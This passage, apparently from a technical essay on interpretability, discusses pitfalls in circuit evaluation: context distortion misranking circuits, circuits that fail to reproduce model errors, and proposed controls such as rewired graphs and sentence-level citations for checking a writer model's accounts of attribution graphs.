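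Suppressing a feature may not remove anything. In all of Jacopin's combinations, the features to be suppressed were already inactive at the position where steering worked, so setting them to negative values added a push in the opposite direction. An account would be wrong to cite such an experiment as evidence that the model relied on those features.

Relative measures can also exaggerate an effect. With one transcoder for Qwen3-0.6B, choosing a different feature to inject changed the best result from 3.5 to 33,860 times the starting probability, but the word's final probability was still below 1%.

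A component that matters can seem irrelevant when other components compensate for its loss. When Ma and Rui replaced the output of single attention heads at the newline in Gemma-3-27B, they found no measurable effect, and replacing the three heads that attended most to the rhyme word did almost nothing. Replacing the top five heads changed the rhyme in 46% of lines. Path patching through the same five raised this to 57%, about nine tenths of the effect of replacing the whole state. An account claiming that a given head plays no part would have passed the single-head test, so such claims need tests on groups of components.

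### When the score prefers the worse circuit

To test whether an account is complete, researchers keep the components it names and replace everything else with zeros, averages over many prompts, or signals from another prompt (*resampling*). The choice of replacement affects the result. In every case, the components they keep receive inputs that differ from those in the normal run. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this *context distortion* in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, and in their autumn paper they examine whether it can make a worse circuit look better.

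The test compares two circuits of the same size. The usual faithfulness score measures how close a circuit's output probabilities are to the full model's. This score is checked against how often each circuit gives the full model's answer on 100 new prompts or, on the year task, any year later than the starting one. A *misranking* is a pair in which the score favours the circuit that does worse on this check. The first candidates were edited versions of published circuits, so a search method could not have caused the misrankings. The table gives the share of misranked pairs for each kind of replacement.

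| Task | Another prompt's signals | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names (Mary and John) | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Years | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On the year task with zeros, the score ranked circuits slightly less accurately than chance, and the circuits it wrongly ranked higher gave a valid year 25.5 percentage points less often. With signals from another prompt, misrankings were rarer, and the circuits wrongly ranked higher did only 1 to 4 points worse on average. But even with those signals, the score misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs among circuits produced by four automatic search methods.

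Some of this may be harmless. A small shift in probability can change the answer when two options are nearly tied, while a larger shift elsewhere may change nothing. The check also uses signals from another prompt, so it doesn't show how either circuit behaves under normal conditions. To test whether context distortion was responsible, Geng and colleagues restored selected signals from the full model, which reversed 96 of 100 misrankings. This is good evidence that distortion contributes, but they chose those 100 from the persistent cases, so the 96% doesn't apply to misrankings in general.

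If a score like this selects the circuit, a writer model can describe that circuit perfectly and still be describing the worse of two candidates. Attribution graphs are less prone to this problem at first, because the software prunes them by influence instead. But the problem returns when someone tests an account by removing everything it doesn't name. Repeating the test with another kind of replacement for the removed parts would show whether the result depends on that choice.

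### Circuits that get the right answer when the model doesn't

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes. The two papers share most of their authors, so they are not independent. On the name task, GPT-2 Small makes only 225 mistakes in one set of 26,000 prompts, so a circuit that reproduced none of them could still agree with GPT-2 on more than 99% of the prompts.

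When averages were used as the replacement, four circuits for this task matched GPT-2's answer on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The published circuit of 26 heads reproduced 15.2% of the errors. Since the task allows only two names, a circuit that doesn't reproduce an error gives the correct name, so it performs the task better than the model it is supposed to explain.

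The missing influences can be at least partly recovered. Zhang and colleagues searched for omitted attention heads at specific positions in the prompt and added 63 head-position pairs to the published circuit. On new prompts, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement with the model on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same size did less well.

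The gap between how well a circuit reproduces correct answers and errors varies by task. One circuit for completing Python documentation reproduced 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct answers. On a set of difficult science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 80.0% of correct answers and 54.9% of errors. But models tend to make errors when they only narrowly prefer one answer, and among correct answers with equally narrow margins, the circuit reproduced only 46.7%. Narrow margins therefore explain the gap on the science questions, though not the one on the name task.

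Reproducing the model's errors isn't sufficient evidence for an account either. Simply shifting GPT-2's circuit scores towards the giver's name reproduced at least as many errors as some of the more elaborate remedies, but it doesn't explain why the model got a particular prompt wrong.

People often want an account because a model has made a mistake. An account based on one of these circuits would explain how GPT-2 finds the right name, and it would usually predict the right name even where GPT-2 fails. This weakness couldn't have shown up in Mahale's explanations, because GPT-2 answered all 50 prompts correctly. Researchers can build an attribution graph for the error itself, but an account of successful runs may mislead them if they apply it to a failure. A direct test is to choose prompts that the target model gets wrong and check whether the account predicts the particular wrong answer.

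### Controls for the writer model

An account can pass every test on the target model even if the writer model recalled the answer instead of using the graph. Checking whether it used the graph requires changing the writer model's input.

One control is to shuffle the labels or rewire the edges. For the Dallas prompt, researchers could keep all the labels but connect "Dallas" directly to "Austin" and leave "Texas" feeding only "say a capital". If the writer model still reports that Texas leads to Austin, it didn't get that claim from the graph. The altered graph has to be believable, because a writer model might recognize an absurd one and correct it from general knowledge. This is a proposal, and no published study appears to have tried it on accounts of attribution graphs. The closest experiment is the one in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, which added noise to an agent's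 results for attention heads. (Jacopin shuffled the weights of Gemma-2-2B, but that tests the steering method, not a writer model.)

Generating several accounts of the same graph shows how much they vary. In related work, *Pitfalls* found that the quality of the agent's groupings differed considerably from run to run. Eidt and Feldhus use a fixed random seed, which hides this variation. A reader should be suspicious of a claim that appears in only three of ten accounts. Even a claim that appears in all ten may be wrong, because the same prior knowledge influences every run.

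A second model could check an account for omitted paths. A program would first calculate the contribution of every path in the pruned graph, and the second model would then match the strongest paths to sentences in the account. In the earlier example with 14 paths, if an account mentioned only Texas, the check would flag the shortcut (+0.22) and a feature that suppresses the answer (−0.10) as missing. None of the systems described so far includes this step, and it couldn't recover anything that pruning had already removed.

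Requiring a citation for every sentence is another proposal, though ELIA's checker already looks up some claims afterwards. A stricter system would require the writer model to attach the relevant nodes and edges as it writes:

| Sentence | Citation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas activates Texas | Dallas → Texas, +3, all of the input to Texas | Accept |
| Texas is the only route to Austin | Texas → Austin, +6, 86% of the input to Austin | Reject, because 14% comes from elsewhere |
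| The model then synthesizes this information | None | Reject |

The share of the input matters because a sentence can cite a real edge and still exaggerate its effect. A program can check the edge, its sign and its share against the graph without using a language model as a judge. It can't check whether the edge exists in the target model, but an experimenter can use the citation to identify exactly which connection to block.
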